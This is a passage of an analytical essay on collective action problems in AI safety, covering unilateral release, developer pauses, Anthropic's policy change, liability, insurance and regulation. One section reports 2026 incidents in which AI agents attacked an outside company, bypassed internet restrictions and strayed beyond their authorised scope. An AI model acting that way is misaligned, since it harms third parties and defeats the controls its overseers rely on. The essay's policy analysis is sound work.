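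The curse is most severe for actions that are only moderately bad. In Bostrom and colleagues' main example, the actors' errors in estimating an action's value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has a 16% chance of mistakenly judging the action beneficial, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. If the true value is −3, the chance that any of ten actors goes ahead is only about 1%. The curse is therefore a greater worry for a release whose harms are debatable than for one that nearly any informed person would recognise as disastrous.

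Two historical cases are possible examples of harm caused by one actor. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept the secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of the debate. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether this did more harm than good. They are more confident that Thomas Austin, a landowner, caused harm when he brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. His action alone was enough to create a lasting plague, and many other people could have done the same.

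The 40% figure holds only if the developers make unrelated mistakes but, like research teams, they may share assumptions. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, the chance of a release falls towards 5%, so the true figure is likely between 5% and 40%.

Commercial interests, by contrast, make it more likely that someone goes ahead. If expected revenue raises each of the four actors' estimates by half a standard deviation, the chance that any one of them misjudges an action with a true value of −1 rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from about 50% to 77%. Trout also expects overconfidence to be common in AI because the industry is young and has many venture-backed start-ups. People who considered the technology too dangerous may never have founded an AI company, so the actors able to release a model are probably more optimistic than informed people in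 general.

### Deferring to the group

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors become less willing to act alone until the group is no longer biased towards acting. They describe three ways to follow it.

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning. This can fail if they don't know who else is in the same position, if they still disagree after talking, or if sharing the evidence would reveal the dangerous information.

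An actor can also correct for the curse on its own. Before publishing, a developer can ask what it would think of the release if it knew that every other developer had considered the same release and held back. If the values of possible actions follow a bell curve around zero, with the same spread as the actors' errors, an actor who is the only one able to act should go ahead when it estimates the action's value at above 0. If two actors could each go ahead, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, about 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* uses this point to argue that the curse affects only actors who ignore their own fallibility. That seems right, but an actor needs a rough idea of how many others could act and how reliable they are to make the correction, and a company that profits from the release has little reason to make it.

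Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but let the group decide. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, cuts the chance of a wrongful release in the ten-developer example from 40% to 5%. A majority vote does better still if the developers' errors are independent, because the chance that six or more of the ten are wrong is about three in a million. If they all make the same mistake, voting leaves the risk at 5%.

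In 1974, American microbiologists set a precedent by agreeing to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing the work.

It is unclear who should vote. A vote among the developers able to release a model leaves out the people the model may harm and anyone who chose not to build one because it seemed too dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt whether an actor that intends to ignore the result should have a say. Following national law can solve the problem within one country, but among countries, the one with the most favourable view of the action is the most likely to allow it.

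The main objection to deference is that it also blocks good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought he should not. Suppose ten people could disclose something the public ought to know, and each has only a 20% chance of recognising this. The chance of disclosure is 89% if they act independently and 0.6% if they follow a majority vote.

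Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, uses this concession against them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a society that was too deferential for other reasons could have benefited from the curse. They also suggest that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg.

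A wider electorate seems especially important for whistleblowers in AI companies. Most people who can expose a hidden safety failure work for the company that exposure would hurt, so a vote among them would favour silence. Commercial interest more often favours action when the decision is whether to release a dangerous model, so deference is easier to defend there than for disclosures of wrongdoing.

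The unilateralist's curse is reversed when an action needs everyone's consent, because one actor's mistake can then block a good action. If ten countries must all approve a useful safety treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails about 40% of the time. Similarly, a rule that lets any one actor stop a model release leads to too few releases instead of too many.

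### Three views of catastrophic risk

One actor can publish model weights alone, but people disagree about whether one actor could also cause an AI catastrophe alone.

In its analysis of government-led development, AI Impacts divided the problem of "friendly AI" (safe superhuman AI that benefits humanity) into parts. It classed the technical problems, such as keeping control of the system, as a single best effort, because one country could solve them for everyone. It compared them to defending the Earth against an asteroid, which at least one country would probably have the means and a reason to do. But a country that controlled such a system could keep the benefits for itself or for its rulers' allies. AI Impacts classed preventing this as mutual restraint, and feared that mistrust between countries would lead to a race in which they cut corners on safety.

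Blomquist and colleagues assign all three aggregation rules:

| Rule | Part of AI safety | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developing standards for assessing safety | Phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer |
| Weakest link | Basic safety and monitoring wherever people develop or use AI | Watching for disease outbreaks in every country |
| Best shot | Technical breakthroughs, such as methods that prove a system will behave as specified | None given |

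The two classifications are mostly compatible, because both treat technical breakthroughs as best-shot goods. The total-effort example is less convincing. Blomquist and colleagues worry that developers will move to places with looser rules. If developers can move, the strictness of the loosest jurisdiction matters more than the combined effort of all jurisdictions. Using standards is therefore closer to a weakest-link good than drafting them is.

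The harder disagreement is about whether one good system can make up for a bad one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. On this view, a safe and capable developer protects even people who have no connection to it. If no such defence works, every capable developer has to be safe. Ordinary preparedness may instead decide the outcome, in which case each repaired computer system and trained emergency team helps a little.

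A simple model can include all three. Suppose each of n developers has an independent 5% chance per year of producing an AI system that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a shared defence stops a fraction d of such systems. The yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.05(1 − d))ⁿ

| Number of developers | No defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 7% | 1.5% |
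| 10 | 40% | 22% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 53% | 14% |

With ten developers and no defence, making one of them perfectly safe lowers the risk only from 40% to 37%. A defence that stops nine in ten dangerous systems lowers the risk to 5%, about as much as making nine of the ten developers perfectly safe. One laboratory may be enough to invent the defence, but the share of dangerous systems stopped also depends on how many people install and maintain it, which is a matter of total effort.

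So part of the dispute is factual, and three facts matter most. The first is the balance between attack and defence. A company can send a software patch to millions of machines in a day, so a high d is at least conceivable for cyberattacks, although many owners install patches late. If an attacker needs to succeed only once and defenders can't prepare for every method, d will stay low.

Warning time matters because a defence helps only if it is ready in time. Suppose the leading developer needs eight months to turn a new capability into a working defence, and a careless rival reaches the same capability five months after the leader. There would be no protection for three months. This reasoning also assumes that the leader doesn't cause the catastrophe itself, because then nobody would have any warning, so the leader's own safety has to come before its usefulness as a defender.

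The number of capable developers matters under every assumption in the table. With 30 developers, a defence that stops nine in ten dangerous systems leaves about as much risk as three developers with no defence. Cheaper training and published weights increase the number of capable developers, so a defence that is good enough today may not be in a few years.

None of these facts is settled, and they probably differ between kinds of harm, so it is a mistake to call AI catastrophe a weakest-link problem without specifying the catastrophe and the defences.

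### How much time a pause buys

A pause is a form of mutual restraint, a kind of good that, according to Barrett's table, needs no financing but is hard to enforce. The nuclear taboo shows that restraint can last. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even where it would have brought a military advantage. AI Impacts hoped that a shared understanding of the danger could create a similar taboo for AI. However, breaking a pause would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, because a company can train a model without its rivals knowing.

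The length of a useful pause depends on which developer would catch up next. Suppose developer A is six months ahead of B and twelve months ahead of C, and A needs nine months of safety work before taking the next step.

| Who pauses for nine months | Delay before anyone takes the next step | Who takes it first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | B |
| A and B | 9 months | A |
| A, B and C | 9 months | A |

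A's pause delays the next step by the length of the pause or by A's lead over the nearest developer that keeps going, whichever is shorter. If A and B pause together for nine months, the delay is as long as if C had paused too. This is not true of a fifteen-month pause, because C would overtake them. The number of developers that must take part therefore depends on how long the pause has to last. This assumes that B and C don't rely on A to make progress. If they learn from A's models or papers, A's pause slows them down too.

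A pause also affects the total risk. Suppose A, the most careful of the three, has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe next year, B has a 5% chance and C a 10% chance.

| Case | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody pauses | 16.2% |
| A pauses, and B and C carry on as before | 14.5% |
| A pauses, and B and C hurry to win its customers, raising their risks to 6% and 12% | 17.3% |
| A pauses, and B and C become more careful, lowering their risks to 4% and 8% | 11.7% |

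When one actor pauses, it removes the risk it was creating. The pause makes the world less safe only if other actors respond by taking enough additional risk to outweigh that reduction, or if everyone loses something the actor would have provided, such as safety research.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a five-step scheme that starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. If one developer's model fails a test, several other developers pause too. The developer whose model failed keeps its lead, so it has less reason to avoid looking for problems. But the others would have to stop because of a test that someone else's model failed, so they would have more reason to dispute the result.

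### Anthropic's change of policy

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't keep the risks from its models at an acceptable level. It dropped this in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports.

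Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not yet happened, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

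Under an exact weakest-link rule, a careful developer's pause would be useless but harmless. Anthropic's argument that the pause could leave the world less safe therefore depends on something like the third row of the table, or on a large loss of safety research. Both are plausible, but the argument is also convenient for a company that would lose revenue by pausing.

Some of Anthropic's promises to delay development or release survive, but they depend on its competitors:

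| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it does |
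| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that costs no more to adopt | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" is a demanding threshold. For AI research, Anthropic's working definition is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, a pause would set Anthropic back the most and do the least good if the others kept going. As in the weakest-link equilibrium, Anthropic promises little beyond what the least careful competitor does. Unlike a player in that game, it also promises to keep its current safeguards against chemical and biological misuse whatever anyone else does.

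The promise to match safe competitors also requires strong evidence about all of them. Suppose four competitors are safe, and Anthropic has an independent 90% chance of getting that evidence about each. It would have evidence about all four only 66% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Williams and Freund first disliked the change and then became more positive. They note that the pause was already conditional, because from the second version of the policy onwards Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. They would rather the company say honestly what it will do than make a promise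 it would probably break.

They also identify drawbacks. A pause by Anthropic would have warned governments more credibly than a report that calls the risk unacceptable while the company continues anyway. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, so some may copy the weaker promise without the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced alongside it. If so, one developer's response to a low minimum would lower the minimum further. Williams and Freund also argue that a company which blames collective action should push harder for regulation. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and the July version still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

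### The pauses of 2026

Two developers paused some of their training in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company during a test. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had since paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

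OpenAI went further in September, when it paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents, and reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

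These pauses are evidence that a developer can pause unilaterally despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a developer will pause for everyone else's sake, because OpenAI had strong reasons of its own. An agent that breaks into other people's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and government investigations, and few businesses want to buy an agent that ignores its instructions. The August training pause was also too short to reduce a company's lead by much. A developer whose model works well, sells well and slightly raises the risk of a distant catastrophe has much less reason to stop.

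They were also responses to incidents. Learning from incidents may be good enough for harms that a developer can notice early and contain, but it doesn't help when the first mistake is irreversible.

### What one company can do alone

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei wanted this because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's July incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage. He wants developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he doesn't propose halting training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are advanced enough to learn from.

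His plan separates what one company can do from what requires others:

| Step | Who has to act | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | One company can start | Companies have secrets to protect |
| Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Several competitors, with government support | Some forms of coordination are legally difficult |
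| Democratic governments coordinate with authoritarian ones | Rival states | Each has to verify that the other complies |

Anthropic committed on its own only to the first step, giving outside evaluators access that is permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also endorsed the call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but not accidents inside the company or theft.

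Evaluators help a joint pause mainly by letting rivals check whether a company is keeping its word. For example, they could supply some of the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's own conditional promises require. The first step, bringing in evaluators, is therefore worth more to everyone if most companies take it, but one company can begin without falling behind because evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves.

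Amodei doesn't want companies to wait for legislation before agreeing on standards, and he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, for this reason, he supports restrictions on advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. In the earlier example, such measures would increase A and B's lead over C, so they could pause for longer even if C didn't. The measures might also make C's government less willing to join a global agreement later.

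By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei had added an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, independent testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself without human control, and a slower pace at the frontier. A legal minimum suits a weakest-link problem because it applies even to the least willing company, though only if that company is within the law's jurisdiction.

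In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes much of this. But he reports that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If so, a company's own interests can make it harder to take even a step it could take alone. He also expects an unwilling company to find ways to satisfy a reporting rule without revealing much.

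Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Thezvi asks whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries and companies. Such a pause, if everyone could verify it, would resolve only the concern about authoritarian states, because the other two arguments don't depend on what others do. A developer that would rather continue even if all its rivals stopped does not have a collective action problem, so assurances about its rivals would not persuade it to pause.

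## Which remedies fit which problem

A developer that would take more care if its rivals did too has a collective action problem that may be solvable. De Neufville and Baum sort the solutions into three types: government regulation, private markets and community self-organisation. For example, a government can require a security test, an insurer can charge more to firms that skip it, and developers can agree among themselves to run it. De Neufville and Baum think each type can help but none is likely to cover every problem, so they suggest a mix that works at different scales.

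The three types of remedy describe who acts, but a law, an insurance policy or an industry body's rules could each require the same minimum level of security. The kind of good and the way efforts combine determine what the remedy has to do.

| Problem | AI example | Remedy | How it works | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good, total effort | Testing for flaws that many models share | Grants, or a fine on whoever can prevent failure most cheaply | The developer takes other people's gains or losses into account | Grants pay for work that would have happened anyway |
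| Public good, best shot | A new way to verify a rival's claims | A prize, or one agreed provider with shared costs | Nobody has to wait for a volunteer | Each developer hopes the others will pay |
| Public good, weakest link | Protecting equally dangerous weights | A minimum standard, with help for laggards | The lowest effort rises | One actor escapes the standard or fakes compliance |
| Club good | Private reports of jailbreaks | Membership that depends on contributing | Members who hold back lose access | Outsiders stay unprotected |
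| Common-pool resource | The server capacity of public websites | Use limits, or a charge for each use | Users bear the cost they cause | Users disguise themselves |
| Mutual restraint | A joint pause | Commitments that depend on what others do | Nobody gives up a lead for nothing | Nobody can check the others |
| Coordination problem | A message format for agents | One standard under neutral control | Following it pays once others do | Rivals hold out for their own format |

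Private goods such as chips are not in the table because ordinary buying and selling usually handles them.

### Grants and prizes for spillovers

Trout considers public grants essential for exploratory safety research. In the earlier example, a firm that kept half the benefit of its research hired 4 researchers at $1 million each, when 16 would have been best. If a government pays half of each salary, the firm hires 16, because it then bears half the cost and receives half the benefit. In general, the share of the cost covered by the grant should equal the share of the benefit that goes to others.

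This grant costs the government $8 million, and the benefit to everyone outside the firm also rises by $8 million, so the firm keeps the entire net gain of $4 million. If the government supports only the researchers beyond the first four, the firm still hires 16, but the grant costs $6 million, and the firm and the public each have a net gain of $2 million. But a firm that expects such a scheme has a reason to cut its research before the scheme begins.

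A prize is useful when one success is enough and the funder can't tell which team will achieve it. In the earlier example, a success was worth $100 million, each team cost $5 million and had a 20% chance, and seven teams were best. Suppose the teams work only for the prize, and those that succeed draw lots for it. A prize of $45 million attracts seven teams, each with expected winnings of about $5.1 million. An eighth team would bring that down to $4.7 million, less than the $5 million each team costs.

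A prize equal to the full $100 million would attract 19 teams, whose combined costs of $95 million would use up nearly all the value of the discovery. Prizes also put the risk on the teams, so a small group without savings may be unable to compete. Grants for the same seven teams would cost about as much as the $45 million prize would on average, but the funder would have to pay even if every team failed.

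### An agreed provider for best shots

If the likely providers are known, they can agree that one of them will do the work and all will pay. In the best-shot version of the four-developer example, three high-stakes developers value success at 10 each and one low-stakes developer values it at 2. Without an agreement, one high-stakes developer supplies 2.30 units and gets 6.70, while the other two high-stakes developers get 9 each. The best level of effort for the group is 3.47 units. If the three high-stakes developers split the cost of that effort equally, each gets 8.53.

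A developer that is sure a rival will do the work prefers to wait and receive a payoff of 9. But if each of the three developers is equally likely to become the provider, their expected payoff without an agreement is only 8.23, so they all have reason to sign. They should therefore agree before it becomes clear which of them would do the work without a contract. The contract also has to pay for the additional effort, because a provider that received a lump sum in advance would still stop at an effort of 2.30.

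### Membership and limits on use

The threat of exclusion can discourage free riding on a club good. In the earlier example of a private pool of flaw reports, a member that hid a flaw saved 3, and full participation was worth 7 a year. If the penalty is one year of exclusion, the others must detect at least 43% of hidden flaws to make hiding unprofitable. With five years of exclusion, about 9% is enough. Excluding a member also hurts the remaining members, because they lose its reports.

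For common-pool resources, the penalty needed to deter misuse also depends on how often offences are detected. In the earlier example, ten developers shared a benchmark, and each could gain a net 2 by training on its questions. A penalty slightly above 2 is enough if every offence is detected, but it has to exceed 20 if only one in ten is. Server capacity is easier to protect because a website can count downloads and charge heavy users, as the Wikimedia Foundation does with its high-volume feed.

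### Helping the laggard

In the weakest-link version of the example, the low-stakes developer supplies only 0.69 units, but the group would do best if everyone supplied 2.08. Moving to that level would leave the low-stakes developer about 0.64 worse off, while the other three would gain 2.36 each, or about 7.1 together.

Any payment between 0.64 and 7.1 can therefore leave all four developers better off, provided the three high-stakes developers split it fairly evenly. If each of them contributes 0.5, the low-stakes developer ends up with 1.17 instead of 0.31, and each high-stakes developer ends up with 6.17 instead of 4.31.

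The payment must depend on effort, because the low-stakes developer would keep an unconditional payment and stay at 0.69. One option is to pay the developer once an inspector confirms that it has reached 2.08. Another is to cover three-quarters of its costs, so that each unit of effort costs it 0.25 and it chooses 2.08 on its own. This subsidy comes to 1.56, more than twice the minimum payment, but it still buys some improvement if the developer falls short.

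In-kind help can have the same effect. If free security software cut the low-stakes developer's cost per unit from 1 to 0.25, the developer would again choose 2.08 units. Cash has to come with inspections, but this help would not require anyone to measure the developer's effort, because software that is useful only for security is hard to misuse.

Even so, somebody has to provide the help, and the three high-stakes developers may all wait for one another. Any one of them would rather pay the whole 0.64 than go without, since it gains 2.36, so helping the laggard is itself a best-shot problem. A subsidy also gives careful developers a reason to pose as careless ones. And if several laggards must all improve, each can hold out for most of the gain, because the others' improvement is worthless without its own.

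### Liability: the cheapest fix or due care

Courts can raise a laggard's effort by making it pay for failures instead. Varian shows that the right rule depends on how efforts combine.

Under total effort, he would fine the actor that can reduce the chance of failure at the lowest cost, and set the fine equal to everyone else's losses. In the earlier case, the low-stakes developer can work at half the others' cost and should do all the work, but it free-rides because it has only 2 at stake. If it must pay a fine of 30 when the system fails, equal to the other three developers' losses, it has 32 at stake, the same as the whole group. It then works until the chance of failure is 1 in 64, the group's optimum.

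If the 30 goes to the other three as damages, they receive the value of success whether or not the system works, so they stop making any effort. This does no harm under total effort, because they weren't supposed to do anything. (Varian warns that overly generous damages could make people want to suffer a failure.)

Under the weakest-link rule, the same damages would ruin the result, because everyone's effort is needed and three fully compensated developers would supply none. Varian therefore recommends a due-care standard, known in law as a negligence rule. The court sets a required level of effort, here 2.08. If the system fails, a developer pays the others' losses only if its effort fell short of that level.

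When the others comply, the low-stakes developer does best to comply too. Its payoff is −0.33 at 2.08 units, but about −14.7 at its old level of 0.69, where it has an even chance of owing 30. There are other equilibria, as usual in weakest-link games, but Varian points out that everyone can tell from the legal standard which one to expect. The rule also works under total effort, so it is the safer choice for a court that doesn't know how efforts combine. But to apply it, the court must know the right level of care, whereas to set a simple fine it only has to measure the damage.

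For AI, the first rule fits a flaw that a model's provider can fix once but that thousands of customers would otherwise each have to work around. Trout sees growing agreement among scholars that developers can usually prevent harm at lower cost than users or operators can. The due-care standard fits dangerous model weights held by several laboratories, because every laboratory has to protect its copy.

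But Trout also notes that courts in practice mostly judge care by comparing a firm with its industry's best practices. If every laboratory protects its weights poorly, each may meet that standard. In the example, a court that took 0.69 as the customary level would change nothing. Someone outside the industry may need to set the level.

### When the damage exceeds the firm's assets

A firm that could owe more than it owns has little reason to prevent the part of a loss that it would never pay. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". If the low-stakes developer in the total-effort example has assets of only 5, it can ignore the other 25 of its fine. It then stops reducing the risk when the chance of failure is 1 in 14 instead of 1 in 64.

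The due-care standard is less sensitive to this problem. A developer that meets the standard escapes liability entirely, so the prospect of even a modest loss can be enough to make it comply. In the weakest-link example, the low-stakes developer supplies the full 2.08 units as long as it has at least about 1.8 to lose.

Trout asked whether AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that the largest technology companies could, many start-ups couldn't, and it was unclear whether OpenAI could. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion then, but by September 2026 it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. But a valuation isn't cash, and it could collapse after the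 accident that victims want compensation for.

Some damage would exceed any company's assets, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Trout hopes that the precautions firms take against insurable disasters will also make uninsurable ones less likely. This is plausible where both have the same causes, such as poor control of AI agents.

### Insurance as a private regulator

Compulsory insurance can restore some of the lost incentive. A start-up with assets of $500 million, for example, might have a 2% yearly chance of causing $2 billion in damage, which it could halve by spending $15 million a year. Uninsured, it would save only $5 million in expected losses, so it has no financial reason to take the precaution. With full cover, the precaution would reduce a fair premium from $40 million to $20 million, which is more than enough to justify the expense. The law has to require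 the cover because the start-up has no reason to insure against harm to others that it would never have to pay for.

This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and adjust the premium. Otherwise, insurance makes matters worse, because an insured firm has less to fear from an accident. Trout's framework compares these two effects. It predicts the greatest benefit for rare catastrophes that harm people other than a firm's customers, where competition gives firms the least reason to be careful. This is a qualitative argument and not an estimate of how many accidents insurance would prevent. He contrasts two laws:

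| | Poorly designed requirement | Better requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Risks | A wide range, including small and frequent accidents | Specific catastrophic risks that insurers may not exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Accepted insurers | Almost any, including a firm's own subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, but no subsidiary that covers only its parent |

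Few insurers would want to sell the second kind of policy. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that even a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6–10% of the insured amount each year, and that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He therefore proposes that governments encourage the leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly.

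A mutual would also be an agreed provider whose costs its members share. It could fund safety research that all its members use, and no rival insurer would benefit from the results without paying. Car insurers have done something similar by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. But Trout doesn't expect an insurer to pay for speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' current products.

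His main precedent is nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators realised that one company's carelessness could turn the public against all of them. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades plants. The industry's mutual insurer sells policies only to INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. The operators used an excludable good, insurance, to protect a non-excludable one, the industry's reputation for safety. However, the plants already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer when the accident happened.

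Two legal scholars, Schwarcz and Wolff, doubt that insurers can price each AI company's risk, since insurers have struggled to do so for cyberattacks. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, replies that a government agency would find AI risks hard to assess too. That is true, but an agency can require a precaution without calculating the price of the risk it reduces. Firms also can't insure themselves against harm they cause on purpose, so insurance mainly addresses accidents.

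### When a weak legal minimum backfires

A government that sets the minimum itself also has to decide who must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* shows that a weak minimum in the wrong place can make AI less safe. In its simplest model, a generalist first does an amount g of safety work on a general-purpose model. A specialist then adds an amount s while adapting the model for customers, and final safety is g + s. Customers pay more for a safer product. If the two firms share that revenue equally and both have the paper's example costs, their payoffs are

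(g + s)/2 − g² for the generalist

(g + s)/2 − s² for the specialist

The table shows what they do under different legal minimums. A specialist's minimum applies to the final product.

| Legal minimum | Generalist's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
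| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the generalist | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, a generalist that did nothing would get a product with a safety level of only 0.25. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.38, the generalist can do nothing and still share the revenue from the safer product. This is Varian's first-mover advantage again, with the law guaranteeing that the second mover will do the work.

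The paper proves that for any fixed division of revenue, unless one firm takes everything, some minimum just below the unregulated level backfires. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire. But lawmakers who only want to remove the worst products without burdening the rest could easily set the minimum too low.

Requiring a minimum from both firms can make both better off, as the last row shows. Each firm's work also earns money for the other, but neither can trust the other to do more than is in its own interest. A legal minimum binds them both, which may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

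These results depend on the model's assumptions that safety earns revenue, costs rise with the square of the work, penalties are strict enough to ensure compliance, and there is only one generalist. If specialists could easily switch to another provider, a generalist that stopped doing safety work might lose its customers. The payoffs also leave out harm to anyone else.

The European Union's AI Act has nearly the opposite gap. Its duties for general-purpose models already apply, but lawmakers have postponed its duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For now, the Act regulates the generalists but largely not the specialists. This corresponds to the fifth row, where the model's outcome is safer than with no regulation but less safe than with regulation of both.

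The EU AI Act applies to Meta even though the company refused to sign the voluntary code of practice. But the Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models depend partly on how much computation went into training, so they may not cover a dangerous model trained with less. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

How much such gaps matter depends on the aggregation rule. Under total effort, a law that covers most developers can still achieve most of the benefit. But in the weakest-link example, suppose a law requires 2.08 units from all four developers and can't reach the low-stakes one. The chance of success stays at 0.50, while each high-stakes developer's payoff falls from 4.31 to 2.92.

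### Conditions for voluntary cooperation

Developers can also try to organise themselves, particularly where no law applies. The idea is older than the current boom. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, were all at OpenAI when they described five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely:

- high trust that others will cooperate
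- a large shared gain if everyone cooperates
- a small loss for a company that cooperates alone
- a small gain for a company that takes advantage of others' cooperation
- a large shared loss if nobody cooperates.

Let p be the probability that the other company cooperates. Write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting alone, and d for the payoff when neither cooperates. A company should cooperate if

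pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

In the first example, where two developers decide whether to test or rush, these payoffs were 3, 1, 4 and 2. Rushing is better by 1 at every value of p, so even complete trust that the other will test doesn't make testing the better choice. If lawsuits cut the lone rusher's payoff to 2.5, a developer should test if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. Changing any one of the four payoffs by another 0.5 in favor of testing lowers that threshold to one-half. Liability can reduce c, and sharing the cost of tests can raise b. Their effects add up, which is one reason to combine remedies that would be too weak alone.

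Askell and colleagues expected trust to reinforce itself, since a company that shows more trust gives others a reason to trust it in return. They added that distrust spreads the same way. They also noted that observers generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor INPO's work and impose real penalties. Self-organisation may therefore work best when a government backs it.

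### Commitments to match others

A company can rely less on trust by promising to do only as much as others do. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* proposes writing such promises as computer code that nobody can change. Each player deposits the most it might have to invest and states how its investment will depend on the others'. A program then finds investments that satisfy everyone's conditions and transfers the money.

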